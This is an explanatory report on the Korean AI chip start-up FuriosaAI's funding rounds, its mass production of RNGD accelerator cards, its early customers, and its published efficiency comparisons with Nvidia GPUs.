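Part of the gap is normal, because a buyer taking control of a whole company usually pays more per share than an investor buying a small stake. The price had risen surprisingly little since March, from Asia Business Daily's estimate of 800 billion won to the 830 billion that investors settled on in July, even though LG had approved RNGD nine days before the announcement. Most of those investors had probably agreed on the terms before LG decided.

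FuriosaAI planned to spend the money on producing RNGD and starting work on its next chip. It also announced two senior appointments. Jeehoon Kang, a computer scientist from the Korean university KAIST, became chief research officer, in charge of the compiler and other software. Youngjin Cho, a former corporate vice president at Samsung Electronics, joined to speed up hardware development for the next chip.

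### The plan for a Series D

Only one source suggests that FuriosaAI planned a larger round before January 2026. AllMind AI's *Korea’s FuriosaAI Plans $300 Million Funding Round Ahead of IPO*, an undated machine-written summary of a news story, describes the company as preparing to raise more than $300 million and asking global banks for proposals to arrange the round. The company wanted more investors from outside Korea. The source is weak, but its account fits later events, since a company asks several banks for proposals before choosing among them.

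On 19 January 2026, Bloomberg reported that FuriosaAI had appointed Morgan Stanley and Mirae Asset Securities, a large Korean investment bank, as joint advisers on a Series D of $300 million to $500 million. Bloomberg cited unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, who also said that FuriosaAI might go public as early as 2027. FuriosaAI and Morgan Stanley declined to comment, and Bloomberg could not immediately reach Mirae Asset.

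If the earlier summary is right, the plan had grown less than the headlines suggest. "$300 million to $500 million" has the same lower limit as "more than $300 million" and adds only an upper limit.

According to Bloomberg's sources, the company would use the money for three things:

- mass production of RNGD
- expansion of the business outside Korea
- development of a third-generation chip

The bridge round was already meant to help with production and the next chip, and FuriosaAI had talked then about selling to companies around the world, so the main change was the scale. The sources did not give a breakdown of the money between production, global sales and the next chip, which carry quite different risks. Production money buys cards that the company can sell within about a year if customers want them. Sales offices and support engineers abroad cost money every month, even without orders,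 and a new chip earns nothing for several years. An investor who believed in RNGD but doubted the third generation would have wanted to know the split.

Bloomberg's report gave no valuation either, as SiliconANGLE's *AI chip developer FuriosaAI reportedly raising up to $500M* (2026) noted. Six days later, KoreaTechDesk cited an estimate of around 3 trillion won from unnamed industry officials. The site converted this to $2.3 billion, but the exchange rate it used for the size of the round gives about $2 billion. It is unclear whether the estimate includes the new money.

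If the new investors had accepted July's $735 million as the pre-money valuation, $500 million would have bought them 40% of FuriosaAI. At a pre-money valuation of $2 billion, it would have bought them 20%, and $300 million would have bought 13%.

KoreaTechDesk also spoke to a FuriosaAI spokesperson, less than a week after the company had declined to comment to Bloomberg. The spokesperson said that FuriosaAI had to get the timing of both mass production and its next product right. Most of its shareholders were financial investors, who want their shares to rise in value, but it was now also talking to strategic investors in the United States, Asia and the Middle East. These are companies with a business interest of their own, such as a data-centre operator that might buy the cards. The spokesperson was more cautious about going public than Bloomberg's sources, saying that FuriosaAI would not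 hurry into an IPO and wanted to prove itself through technology and revenue first.

### Other chip start-ups that winter

On 21 January, two days after the report about FuriosaAI, Bloomberg's *SambaNova Said to Seek Funding After Intel Takeover Talks Stall* (2026) reported that SambaNova, an American maker of AI chips, was also seeking $300 million to $500 million. Its negotiations over a sale to Intel had stalled, even though Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, was also SambaNova's chairman. SambaNova then turned to other technology companies and chipmakers for investment, and Intel was considering putting in more money too.

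Groq took a different route, raising $750 million in 2025 and then making a deal with Nvidia that Dina (2026), in *Nvidia is in talks with chip designer Rebellions*, classes as "licence-and-hire". In such a deal, the larger company pays for the right to use a start-up's technology and hires some of its people, without buying the start-up. The larger company gets most of what it wants from a takeover, usually faster, and the start-up's investors can get money out. The start-up survives but may have lost the engineers who would have designed its next chip.

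The Groq deal supported the idea behind FuriosaAI's RNGD, because it showed that Nvidia, already the market leader, thought a specialised inference design was worth paying for. But the deal could also make Nvidia a stronger competitor, since it could now use that design in its own products and sell them with its software and to its existing customers.

Bloomberg's reports from these months give the following sums for FuriosaAI and its competitors:

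| Company | When | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebellions (South Korea) | September 2025 | raised $250 million | $1.4 billion |
| d-Matrix (US) | November 2025 | raised $275 million | $2 billion |
| Groq (US) | 2025 | raised $750 million | not given |
| Etched (US) | by January 2026 | $500 million round | not given |
| Cerebras (US) | January 2026 | sought $1 billion | $22 billion |
| SambaNova (US) | January 2026 | sought $300–500 million | not given |
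| FuriosaAI (South Korea) | January 2026 | sought $300–500 million | not given |

The closest comparison is Rebellions, another Korean AI chip designer that needed money for mass production and had the Korea Development Bank as a shareholder. Two months after FuriosaAI's bridge round, investors valued Rebellions at almost twice as much as FuriosaAI. They included the British chip designer Arm and Samsung's venture capital unit, according to Bloomberg's *AI Chip Startup Rebellions Gets Funds at $1.4 Billion Value* (2025). FuriosaAI said in January that it was looking for strategic investors of this kind. The American start-up d-Matrix, already backed by Microsoft's venture fund, added Qatar's sovereign wealth fund as an investor, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed D-Matrix Hits $2 Billion Value as Qatar Invests* (2025).

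These rounds also allow a rough estimate of the missing valuation. If the published valuations are post-money, Rebellions sold about 18% of its shares and d-Matrix about 14%. Selling 18% for $300 million would imply a post-money valuation of about $1.7 billion, and selling 14% for $500 million would imply about $3.6 billion. The estimate of 3 trillion won falls in the lower part of that range. It was ambitious for a company that investors had valued at $735 million six months earlier, but in line with what they were paying for its competitors.

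### Independence or a sale, as it looked in January 2026

Meta's offer was ten months old by then, and nothing suggests it was still open. But shareholders would face the same choice if another company offered to buy FuriosaAI, and they could begin to judge whether refusing Meta had been a good decision.

They had kept 83% of the company after the bridge round, so the company had to be worth about $960 million before the Series D for their share to match Meta's $800 million offer. At the July valuation, their share was still worth less than that. At 3 trillion won before the new money, it would be worth about $1.7 billion, twice what Meta had offered, but only on paper and only if investors accepted an estimate from unnamed officials.

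If success would have brought the shareholders $1.7 billion and failure nothing, refusing $800 million was a good bet as long as the chance of success was at least about 47%. But even a failing chip company usually has something to sell. If its patents and engineers would still bring the shareholders $300 million, a chance of about 36% would be enough. Nvidia's deal with Groq made such a sale more plausible, because it showed that a large company would pay for an inference start-up's technology and people without wanting the rest.

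The business argument for independence had also become stronger since March. FuriosaAI had LG as a customer, which it could hardly have kept as Meta's in-house design team. TSMC was about to deliver the first mass-produced chips. Investors were putting hundreds of millions of dollars into similar companies, and a Korean company with a finished product could expect to get some of that money. A sale in March 2025 would have come just before a large rise in the prices investors paid for AI chip start-ups.

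In March 2025, DSC's chief executive, Yoon Geon-su, had argued to the parliamentary committee in favour of a sale. He called foreign interest in Korean start-ups very welcome, and said that Korean venture capital could build a company up to unicorn size but struggled to take it further. He had a financial interest in a sale, with a stake worth at least $80 million at Meta's price, but the bridge round supported his argument. FuriosaAI needed some 40 institutions to raise $125 million, and its valuation ended up almost exactly at the unicorn threshold. To go further, it had to persuade foreign investors who could just as easily buy shares in d-Matrix or Cerebras.

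Meta's ownership would have removed most of this problem, because Meta could have paid for production and the next chip out of its profits and would have been a guaranteed user of whatever FuriosaAI designed. An independent FuriosaAI had to keep raising money and diluting its owners, and it would bear the loss if it ordered many thousands of cards that customers did not want. RNGD was also getting older. FuriosaAI had unveiled it in August 2024, and competitors would release at least one new generation of chips while FuriosaAI was still paying to produce RNGD.

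SambaNova's experience supported arguments both for and against refusing Meta's offer. It had been willing to sell and still had no buyer, so a start-up could not count on a second offer after turning down the first. But its owners had also spent months in talks and the company ended up looking for investors anyway, which might have happened to FuriosaAI too if it had kept negotiating with Meta.

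Refusing Meta's offer looked like a better decision in January 2026 than it had the previous July, mainly because the price of comparable companies had risen so much. The higher prices would help FuriosaAI only if it closed the round before investor sentiment changed. Its bargaining position in January depended mostly on RNGD, and investors would soon be able to see how many of the cards it could make and sell. FuriosaAI raised $620 million, more than the $500 million upper limit of its target, but not until October.

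## January to September 2026: mass production and the first customers

FuriosaAI received its first 4,000 mass-produced RNGD units in January 2026 and aimed to reach 20,000 by the end of the year. By September a Korean web portal was using the chip to write search summaries, Samsung's IT services company was renting it out, and the developers of a data centre in Stockholm planned to install thousands of cards. Sales figures for the cards are much harder to find than FuriosaAI's production plans.

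### The first batch

In January, an anonymous source told Bloomberg that FuriosaAI would receive its first mass-produced chips from TSMC later that month (BusinessWorld, 2026). FuriosaAI announced on 27 January that it had received 4,000 units from TSMC and ASUS, the Taiwanese computer maker that mounts the chips on cards (reprinted in StorageNewsletter, *RNGD Enters Mass Production*, 2026).

A day later Seok, a reporter at the Korean site DigitalToday, wrote that FuriosaAI had received 4,000 chips from TSMC and would start shipping them as cards that week. Both accounts give the same number, but ASUS may not yet have mounted all the chips on cards. Each card carries one chip, so the batch could fill at most 4,000 cards, or 500 of FuriosaAI's eight-card servers. A chip usually spends about three months in an advanced factory, so TSMC probably started the batch in autumn 2025, soon after the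 bridge round raised money for production.

The units went to FuriosaAI, not to its customers, which is easy to miss in headlines about thousands of accelerators "shipped by TSMC". Seok mentions a single order, placed in early January by an affiliate of a Korean conglomerate, but does not name the buyer or give the number of cards.

### From 1,000 a month to 20,000 a year

FuriosaAI announced the target of 20,000 for 2026 along with the first batch. On 28 February, KoreaTechDesk reported that output was around 1,000 chips a month and that the company planned to reach 2,000 to 3,000 by the end of the year.

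At 1,000 a month, a full year's output would be only 12,000, so the target depends on how early the increase comes. The table counts January's 4,000 separately and shows three ways the rest of the year could have gone:

| Monthly output from February to December | Total for those 11 months | Total for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1,000, then jumps to 3,000 in December | 13,000 | 17,000 |
| Rises evenly from 1,000 to 2,000 | 16,500 | 20,500 |
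| Rises evenly from 1,000 to 3,000 | 22,000 | 26,000 |

The monthly rates are therefore high enough to meet the annual target if output began to rise in the spring, but not if most of the increase came late. If only 1,000 of the 4,000 count as January output and the rest belong to 2025, each total drops by 3,000, and output would have to reach about 2,500 a month by December to total 20,000 for the year.

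FuriosaAI kept to the target all year. On 31 July, the company said in *Furiosa RNGD powers AI-generated overviews for millions of users on Daum* (2026) that 20,000 chips were "on track for delivery this year", but it didn't say how many had arrived. A steady rise to 2,000 a month would have brought the total to about 11,500 by then. In October the company still expected to produce 20,000, according to its press release, reprinted by Design & Reuse as *FuriosaAI Secures $620 Million Series D*.

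Plans for 2027 varied more. 이 (2026), in *퓨리오사AI, NPU 내년 '4만장' 2배 증산…엔비디아 독점에 도전*, reported on 13 July, from industry sources, that FuriosaAI would make 40,000 to 50,000 cards. At the end of July the company gave a figure of two to three times its 2026 volume, or 40,000 to 60,000. By October it had settled on "over 40,000", the bottom of both ranges. The company's exhibitor entry for a Berlin electronics fair in September, IFA Berlin's *FuriosaAI*, gives a much larger number, with production "ramping to 100K+ units in 2026-2027". With 20,000 in 2026, that would require at least 80,000 in 2027, so the figure looks promotional. The October figure is newer, and FuriosaAI tied it to supplies it said it had already arranged.

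Even 40,000 a year means more than 3,300 a month, above the highest rate KoreaTechDesk gave for the end of 2026, so production would have to keep growing after December. 이 attributes the larger plan to real customer demand, but also quotes a FuriosaAI official who pointed out that many chip companies had developed good technology and then failed to expand their market.

### The memory shortage

Each RNGD card carries two stacks of HBM3, so FuriosaAI needs 40,000 stacks for its 2026 target and more than 80,000 for 2027. The Korean memory maker SK hynix supplies the stacks, according to The Next Web's *South Korea's FuriosaAI brings its Nvidia-challenger chips to Europe*.

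Even the largest buyers had trouble getting enough HBM in 2026. One bad memory chip can ruin a whole stack, so taller stacks fail more often, and manufacturers need time to raise the share of working stacks for each new type. *HBM 공급난에 엔비디아·AMD 사양 조정…삼성·SK 몸값 더 오르나* (권, 2026) reported in August that Nvidia was considering less memory for Rubin Ultra, an accelerator planned for 2027. Nvidia had intended to give each one up to a terabyte, but some prototypes had only 192 or 256 gigabytes. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said her company could also adjust the memory on its chips where customers would benefit little from more.

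FuriosaAI buys its memory from SK hynix, which also supplies Nvidia. In July, Nvidia and SK Group, the conglomerate that SK hynix belongs to, announced a $500 billion partnership. It includes a long-term supply of HBM4 for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, according to *NVIDIA Secures SK Hynix HBM Memory In $500B AI Infrastructure Deal* (Lilly, 2026). RNGD uses HBM3, an older type, which may help because Nvidia's newest chips do not compete for it directly. But SK hynix has an obvious reason to use its factories for the memory its biggest customer wants, which could make HBM3 harder to get.

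40,000 RNGD cards need a total of 1.92 million gigabytes of memory, as much as 7,500 Rubin Ultras with 256 gigabytes each. SK hynix can fit in an order that small without much trouble, but it could also put the order off if a larger customer needs more.

In October FuriosaAI said it had secured the memory and factory capacity for more than 40,000 cards in 2027, Dina reported. This is probably the most useful thing it could have told investors about production, since Micron, an American memory maker, expects the memory shortage to get worse into 2028. "Secured" could mean contracts with fixed quantities, a fixed price and a deposit paid, or something looser. If the price can still change, a longer shortage would cut into FuriosaAI's margin on every card.

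Because of the shortage, FuriosaAI has to reserve supplies for 2027 before it knows who will buy most of the cards. This could let it sell cards while some competitors are waiting for parts, but if customers don't come, it will have paid for an ageing product.

KoreaTechDesk's industry sources also described two planned versions of RNGD with HBM3E, a newer type of memory. Renegade+ would have about 72 gigabytes instead of 48. Renegade+ Max would put two chips and four stacks on one card, for about 144 gigabytes, and the sources expected mass production in the second half of 2026. The larger card would ease RNGD's memory limit, because a 70-billion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would leave about half the space free for users' conversations. But each card would use as many stacks as two ordinary RNGD cards, which makes it awkward to launch during a shortage.

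### Customers in Korea

FuriosaAI's announcements tend to put buyers, suppliers and hosts together as partners. They had reached very different stages by the end of September 2026:

| Company | Connection with RNGD | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research | Runs its EXAONE language models on it | Signed contract; in commercial use, according to FuriosaAI |
| Samsung SDS | Rents it out through its cloud | Live service |
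| Upstage and Daum | Use it for search summaries | Live service, on FuriosaAI's own servers in July |
| SysOne | Sells it to public institutions | Signed distribution agreement |
| Equinix, Lisbon | Houses servers that European companies can test | Trial site |
| ASUS | Makes the cards and plans to help sell servers | Supplier and sales partner |
| I/ONX and Velox, Stockholm | Intend to install more than 8,800 cards | Plan |

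LG AI Research has the longest history with the chip. It installed RNGD in its data centre in Seoul's Koreit Tower and then worked with FuriosaAI on a server for other companies, according to GamesBeat's *LG AI Research taps FuriosaAI to get 2.25X better LLM inference performance*. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Gets a Rival*, citing Bloomberg, reported that when LG approved the chip in July 2025, it planned to use RNGD in EXAONE servers for electronics, finance and logistics, and for ChatEXAONE, its in-house AI assistant.

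Commercial use took longer. A year after the approval, 이 still described RNGD's use in LG's services as yet to come. It had apparently begun by 11 September, because 권 (2026) listed LG AI Research among the companies using RNGD in commercial services in *퓨리오사AI, 싱가포르 법인 설립…RNGD 아태 공략 본격화*. FuriosaAI repeated this in October. If the dates are right, LG took around 21 months to get from its first tests to commercial use. FuriosaAI caused part of the delay, because it had no mass-produced cards until January 2026. New customers should be quicker, but one that begins testing in late 2026 may still not place a large order before 2028 if it is as careful as LG was.

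Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT services company, launched its rental service on 20 July (강, 2026, *삼성SDS, 퓨리오사 '레니게이드' 기반 NPUaaS 출시…AI 인프라 확산 박차*). The servers are in its data centre in Dongtan, south of Seoul, and customers can rent one, two, four or eight cards (ServerNews, 2026, *Samsung запустила в Южной Корее NPUaaS на базе ИИ-ускорителей FuriosaAI RNGD*). A bank unsure about leaving Nvidia can try its chatbot on a rented card for a few weeks without buying one, which removes much of the risk of switching. The drawback for FuriosaAI is that one rented card can serve many such trials in turn. Samsung SDS would buy more cards if the service were busy, but the launch alone does not show that it is.

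Daum, a Korean web portal run by AXZ, summarizes its search results with Solar, a language model from the Korean AI developer Upstage. At an online briefing on 15 July, AXZ, Upstage and FuriosaAI announced the service as the first commercial one to combine a Korean AI chip, model and application (유, 2026, *업스테이지·다음·퓨리오사AI 뭉쳤다···국산 '풀스택 소버린 AI' 첫 상용화*). The chip is Korean in design, but TSMC and ASUS make the card in Taiwan. By 31 July the service was running on RNGD and generating about 500 million tokens a day for millions of users, according to FuriosaAI.

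That averages about 5,800 tokens per second. Choi and colleagues measured 3,265 tokens per second on one card with an 8-billion-parameter model, so two cards would be enough in ideal conditions. Daum would need more in practice because Solar may be larger, the chip also has to process the web pages it summarises, traffic has peaks, and users expect immediate answers. If each card manages only 300 tokens per second and peak traffic is five times the average, Daum would need about 100 cards, or 2.5% of the first batch. A service with millions of users is good evidence that the hardware and software work, but FuriosaAI would need hundreds of customers like Daum to sell 40,000 cards a year.

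The service also ran on FuriosaAI's own servers at first. The company planned to move it to Samsung SDS, which would give the rental service a large regular user. Until then, FuriosaAI may earn some computing income from Daum's traffic, but this does not mean that Daum or Upstage has bought any cards. FuriosaAI says adapting Solar took days and required no changes to the model's code. This supports its claims for the compiler, but its own engineers helped, and a customer without their help might need longer. The partners were also considering moving Daum's embedding models from ordinary processors to RNGD. These models turn text into lists of numbers so that a search engine can compare meanings.

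KoreaTechDesk reported in February that SysOne, an IT infrastructure company, had signed an agreement to distribute RNGD cards and servers to Korean government institutions. A distributor can reach many public buyers that FuriosaAI's small sales team could not deal with individually, but the agreement's value depends on how much those institutions order. In an interview on 3 September, published in *퓨리오사AI "에이수스와 NPU 카드 넘어 AI 인프라로 협력 확대"* (권, 2026), Paik said that adoption was in progress in the public sector, in finance and at power plants, but he did not name the customers.

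In the same interview, Paik gave ASUS much of the credit for turning RNGD into a card that can be mass-produced. The two companies have worked together since FuriosaAI's first chip. Paul Ju, a senior vice president at ASUS, said his company would also use its sales network and suppliers to support RNGD servers abroad, where customers would need local sales staff and maintenance. This could help with buyers who worry that a start-up may not survive, because they can deal with an established manufacturer instead.

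The two companies also spoke of building AI infrastructure of hundreds of megawatts up to several gigawatts. FuriosaAI's planned output for 2027 would draw about 15 megawatts in the company's own servers. A 100-megawatt installation would need nearly 270,000 cards, more than six years' production at the 2027 rate.

### Lisbon and the offices abroad

In February Paik said FuriosaAI was building reference data centres in Korea, the United States, Portugal and Malaysia, where potential customers can try the hardware before they order. The Portuguese one is at LS2, a Lisbon data centre owned by Equinix, an American company that rents out data-centre space. On 7 July FuriosaAI (2026) announced it was installing RNGD servers there so European companies could test them with current models.

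The Next Web reported that the cards had been "switched on", although the company had said only that installation was under way. By September, *정수기부터 英 AI 인프라까지…K-팹리스, 실제 공급 늘린다* (권, 2026) described the servers as installed. Either way, Lisbon is a trial site. Paik called Equinix a new distribution channel, and nothing in the announcement suggests that Equinix bought the cards for its own use.

FuriosaAI has a compiler laboratory and a new office in Lisbon, and another office in Silicon Valley. In September it set up a subsidiary in Singapore under Addison Chi, its vice president for Asia-Pacific sales, to help customers there from the first tests to full use. Such offices are hard to avoid, because a company that depends on its compiler needs engineers nearby when a customer's model runs badly.

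### The Stockholm project

The largest number of cards linked to any customer is for a data centre that was still under construction. On 4 August FuriosaAI (2026) announced a partnership with two companies in Stockholm. Velox is developing the building and will operate it. I/ONX HPC, an American AI infrastructure company, will supply computer systems that combine RNGD with GPUs. FuriosaAI will provide the cards, software and technical support. Other companies will rent the computing power.

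| Stage | Electrical capacity | RNGD cards |
|---|---|---|
| First phase, early 2027 | 2 MW | 1,800 |
| Later in 2027 | 8 MW more | Part of the later 7,000 or more |
| Full site, no date given | 15 MW in total | More than 8,800 in total |

Reports differed on how firm this is. Jo reported in The Investor, a Korean business site, that FuriosaAI "will supply" more than 8,800 accelerators. FuriosaAI was more careful in its English announcement, writing that I/ONX "plans to deploy" 1,800 cards in the first phase "under the project framework", with more than 7,000 planned for later phases. Such a framework usually sets out who does what and roughly how much equipment the project will need, and the buyer commits its money later with separate purchase orders.

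The announcement also says that the partners still had to complete technical validation, software integration and supply planning over the following months. Velox had only recently broken ground. The English wording therefore fits the state of the project better, and all 8,800 cards are best described as planned. The first 1,800 are more likely to be installed than the rest, because they have a date and would go into the first section to open.

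To be ready in early 2027, those 1,800 cards would probably have to come from 2026 production, and they would make up 9% of it. The full 8,800 would equal about 22% of planned 2027 output, though some may not be needed until later. FuriosaAI would have to reserve memory for the later phases before it could be sure that Velox would finish them on time, or that I/ONX would find the money and tenants to fill them. If the project slipped by a year, FuriosaAI might have to find other buyers for thousands of cards.

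The power figures suggest that RNGD would have the smaller role in Stockholm. The first 1,800 cards draw 324 kilowatts alone, or 675 kilowatts if they need as much supporting equipment as FuriosaAI's own servers. That is between a sixth and a third of the first phase's 2 megawatts, and the share falls to between 11% and 22% for the full site. Much of the rest would presumably go to the GPUs, which Jo says will handle training and other work while RNGD runs language models and AI agents.

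This arrangement may suit FuriosaAI well, because customers could use both RNGD and Nvidia chips, and I/ONX could move work to whichever did it more cheaply. But customers could leave their inference on the GPUs, especially if those had spare capacity, so FuriosaAI would have to show that RNGD was cheaper at the same site.

### How many cards FuriosaAI has sold, and at what price

The figures of 4,000, 20,000 and 40,000 all describe production. FuriosaAI did not say in its January and July announcements how many cards customers had bought, and most of the cards expected in 2026 have no known buyer. Daum probably needs about a hundred at most, Stockholm would take 1,800 if it goes ahead on time, and the orders from LG, Samsung SDS and the unnamed conglomerate affiliate could range from a few dozen cards to several thousand. FuriosaAI may have large orders that it has agreed not to disclose,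 which is common in this business. Without such orders, it would end the year with a lot of unsold cards.

DeepX, another Korean chip designer, has firmer evidence of demand. The company, which makes small AI chips for appliances and robots, reported 77 purchase orders worth more than $13 million, according to 권's September survey of Korean chip companies. FuriosaAI's revenue for 2025 was 5.74 billion won, about $4 million, but that was before mass production, so it is a weak guide to demand in 2026.

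None of FuriosaAI's publicly named customers in 2026 was among the largest American or Middle Eastern cloud companies, which buy accelerators by the tens of thousands. In February, KoreaTechDesk called sales to these companies uncertain and warned that FuriosaAI might come to depend on a few customers or have to cut its prices to win an important one.

The price is hard to determine because FuriosaAI lists none on its product page and asks buyers to contact its sales team. Large buyers usually negotiate discounts, so even a list price would be only a rough guide to what FuriosaAI earns. Each $1,000 difference in the price per card changes the value of 20,000 cards by $20 million.

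## RNGD against Nvidia's chips: what the published tests show

FuriosaAI sells RNGD mainly on performance per watt. In most of the comparisons it has published since 2024, RNGD did between 1.3 and 2.25 times as much work per watt as the Nvidia chip it was compared with. The first version of one blog post reported that RNGD served up to 7.4 times as many users per kilowatt, at a speed few chatbots need. FuriosaAI produced these comparisons alone or with a customer or partner.

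| Published | Model | Nvidia chip | Conditions | RNGD's advantage per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-J 6B, 8-bit | L40S | MLPerf scenario, measured power | 1.6 times |
| July 2025 | EXAONE 3.5, 7.8B and 32B | A100 | Context windows of 4,000 and 32,000 tokens | 2.25 times |
| April 2026 | Qwen3-32B | RTX Pro 6000 | Four cards each, 20–40 tokens per second for each user, rated server power | 1.8–2 times |
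| August 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 8-bit | RTX Pro 6000 | Four cards each, up to 256 requests at once | 1.3–1.5 times |
| By November 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 8-bit | RTX Pro 6000 | Four cards each, prompts of 1,000 and 31,000 tokens, rated server power | Up to 2 times |

The results vary mostly because the Nvidia chips differ in age and because FuriosaAI did not always count power in the same way.

### LG AI Research's evaluation

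LG tested RNGD on the 7.8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of its EXAONE 3.5 model. In July 2025 FuriosaAI announced that the chip had delivered 2.25 times the performance per watt of "a GPU-based solution" while meeting LG's requirements for speed and delay. FuriosaAI did not specify those requirements. The test took about seven months according to Bloomberg and eight according to Asia Business Daily's *LG EXAONE Adopts FuriosaAI Chip, Signals Shift from GPU*.

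The announcement also didn't name the GPU. FuriosaAI's current product page gives LG's gain as 2.3 times "vs. A100", which is almost certainly the same result rounded up. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020 and had released two newer generations by the time LG finished testing. The comparison made sense for LG if it had A100s to replace, but it is a poor guide for choosing between RNGD and a new Nvidia chip.

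Numerical precision may explain part of the gain. RNGD reaches its peak speed with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the A100 has no circuits for. FuriosaAI did not state which format either chip used. If RNGD ran 8-bit weights and the A100 ran 16-bit ones, RNGD read half as much data from memory for each token.

FuriosaAI gave speeds only for the 32-billion-parameter model, running on four RNGD cards with a batch size of one. The cards produced 60 tokens per second with a 4,000-token context window and 50 with a 32,000-token window. Four cards can read 6,000 gigabytes per second from memory, which would limit them to about 188 tokens per second with 8-bit weights or 94 with 16-bit weights. At 60 tokens per second, LG therefore got about a third of the memory limit if the weights were 8-bit, or two-thirds if they were 16-bit. That is fast enough for a chatbot, but nobody outside FuriosaAI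 and LG can check the 2.25 figure without the A100's speed in the same test.

RNGD ran a newer type of model much faster. Two cards served gpt-oss-120B at 5.8 milliseconds per token, or about 172 tokens per second, at the opening of OpenAI's Seoul office in 2025, according to FuriosaAI (2025). The model uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token, so the cards read far less data from memory. FuriosaAI gave no Nvidia figure for the demonstration.

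FuriosaAI also said that a rack of RNGD servers produced 3.75 times as many tokens as a GPU rack within the same power limit. The ratio would have been 2.25 if both racks had drawn all the power they were allowed. It could have been 3.75 if the GPU rack used only 60% of its allowance because another server would not fit. FuriosaAI's *LG CNS deploys RNGD for cloud inference*, about LG's IT services company, gives a ratio of 3.5 for racks.

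### The RTX Pro 6000, card for card

When FuriosaAI closed its Series D in October 2026, it claimed that one RNGD card matched the throughput of one Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 and served twice as many users per kilowatt. Peddie (2026), in *FuriosaAI raises $620 million for RNGD*, objected that the company named no model, batch size, precision or latency target, and advised buyers to treat the figures as a vendor's claims until independent tests confirm them.

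The claim probably rests on tests FuriosaAI had published earlier in the year, all with Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The RTX Pro 6000 is a newer chip than the A100, but it belongs to Nvidia's workstation line. According to Nebius, a cloud company that rents out the server version, that version has 96 gigabytes of GDDR7, the kind of memory used in graphics cards. It has no HBM and reads about 1,600 gigabytes per second, close to RNGD's 1,500. With nearly the same bandwidth, the two cards should generate text at roughly the same speed.

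The most useful of these tests appears in *Benchmarking RNGD on Backend.AI* (2026), a white paper that FuriosaAI wrote with Lablup, a Korean company whose Backend.AI software manages accelerators. It reports that four RNGD cards reached 95% of the throughput of four RTX Pro 6000s with 256 requests at once. Across the test, RNGD drew 30% to 44% less power, and its throughput per watt was 1.3 to 1.5 times as high. These results support the first half of the October claim but fall well short of the second.

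The twofold figure depends on rated power. For the figure on its product page, FuriosaAI measured throughput on four cards of each make, scaled it up to eight-card servers and divided by each server's maximum power draw, 3.0 kilowatts for RNGD and 6.5 for Nvidia. By these ratings, the RNGD server draws 54% less power, a larger difference than in the white paper. Nvidia's card probably runs below its maximum power for much of the test because its arithmetic circuits are waiting for data from memory.

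The calculation can be written as:

advantage per kilowatt = (RNGD's throughput ÷ Nvidia's throughput) × (6.5 ÷ 3.0)

If the cards were equally fast, the advantage would be 2.17. FuriosaAI's "up to 2×" therefore means that RNGD was at best about 92% as fast as the Nvidia card. At one point on the company's chart, where each user gets 37 tokens per second, the advantage is 1.66. RNGD's throughput there is 77% of the Nvidia card's, so it is generous to say that RNGD "matches" the card in that part of the range.

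These tests all used 8-bit numbers. The RTX Pro 6000 can also calculate in 4-bit, while RNGD can store weights in 4 bits but cannot multiply in that format. Akamai, an American cloud company, found that the RTX Pro 6000 was 1.32 times as fast in 4-bit as in 8-bit when handling 100 requests at once. If Qwen3-32B sped up by as much without using more power, RNGD's lead in the white paper would almost disappear. A buyer willing to accept the loss of accuracy should test both cards with 4-bit versions of the model.

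### How a speed target changes the result

Operators often promise each user a minimum speed and count how many users a server can handle without falling below it. This is a sensible way to test a chatbot, but a small change in throughput can cause a very large change in the count.

FuriosaAI's software improved between 14 February and 13 March 2026. With four cards serving 32 users, total throughput rose from about 750 tokens per second to 1,100, or from 23 to 34 per user. With 64 users, it rose from 1,200 to 1,500, or from 19 to 23 per user. If each user needs 30 tokens per second, the cards could serve 32 users in March but not in February. By FuriosaAI's count, capacity rose more than eightfold, from 5.8 users to 47.5, although throughput rose by only 25% to 47%.

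FuriosaAI published two versions of a blog post about these results, both dated 2 April. The earlier one, *RNGD serves up to 7.4× more SLO-compliant users than RTX Pro 6000* (2026), used a target range of 30 to 50 tokens per second per user. At 30, an eight-card RNGD server handled about 95 users and the Nvidia server about 94, so nearly all of RNGD's advantage came from its lower rated power. At 50, RNGD served 3.4 times as many users per card, and multiplying by the power ratio gives the 7.4 in the title. FuriosaAI puts normal reading speed at 15 to 25 tokens per second, so few operators need 50 for a chatbot.

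FuriosaAI's *RNGD outperforms RTX Pro 6000 with the latest SDK* (2026), the version now linked from its product page, changes the range to 20 to 40 tokens per second. RNGD's power-adjusted advantage falls to 1.8 times at 20 tokens per second, 1.9 at 30 and 2 at 40. The post lists server power ratings of 3 kilowatts for RNGD and 6.6 for Nvidia, so RNGD's advantage would be 2.2 times if both cards served the same number of users. The lower figures therefore imply that the Nvidia card served somewhat more users at every speed. Elsewhere in the post, however, an RNGD server handles 46 users at 40 tokens per second and an Nvidia server handles 41. Both sets of figures can be right only if FuriosaAI adjusted for power in some other way.

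RNGD produced the first token sooner. At a target of 30 tokens per second, users waited 1.1 to 2.1 seconds with RNGD and 2.7 to 4.4 seconds with Nvidia. The white paper also reports a shorter wait for RNGD, at less than a second for up to 32 requests, compared with more than 2.9 seconds for Nvidia. Prompt processing depends mainly on arithmetic, and the RTX Pro 6000 has the higher peak arithmetic speed, so the gap may come more from how the software schedules new requests. If so, Nvidia's users could narrow it by changing the settings.

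### Per watt, per card and per dollar

FuriosaAI's figures for 37 tokens per second per user are enough to rank the two cards in three ways. RNGD's price is not public, so the table uses two hypothetical prices. The list price of Nvidia's card is $16,000, double its March 2025 price, according to an August report, *Nvidia doubles RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell's MSRP to a staggering $16,000* (Nasir, 2026).

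| Tokens per second | RNGD | RTX Pro 6000 |
|---|---|---|
| Per card | 292 | 381 |
| Per kilowatt of rated server power | 779 | 469 |
| Per $1,000 of card price | 29 if RNGD costs $10,000, 19 if it costs $15,000 | 24 |

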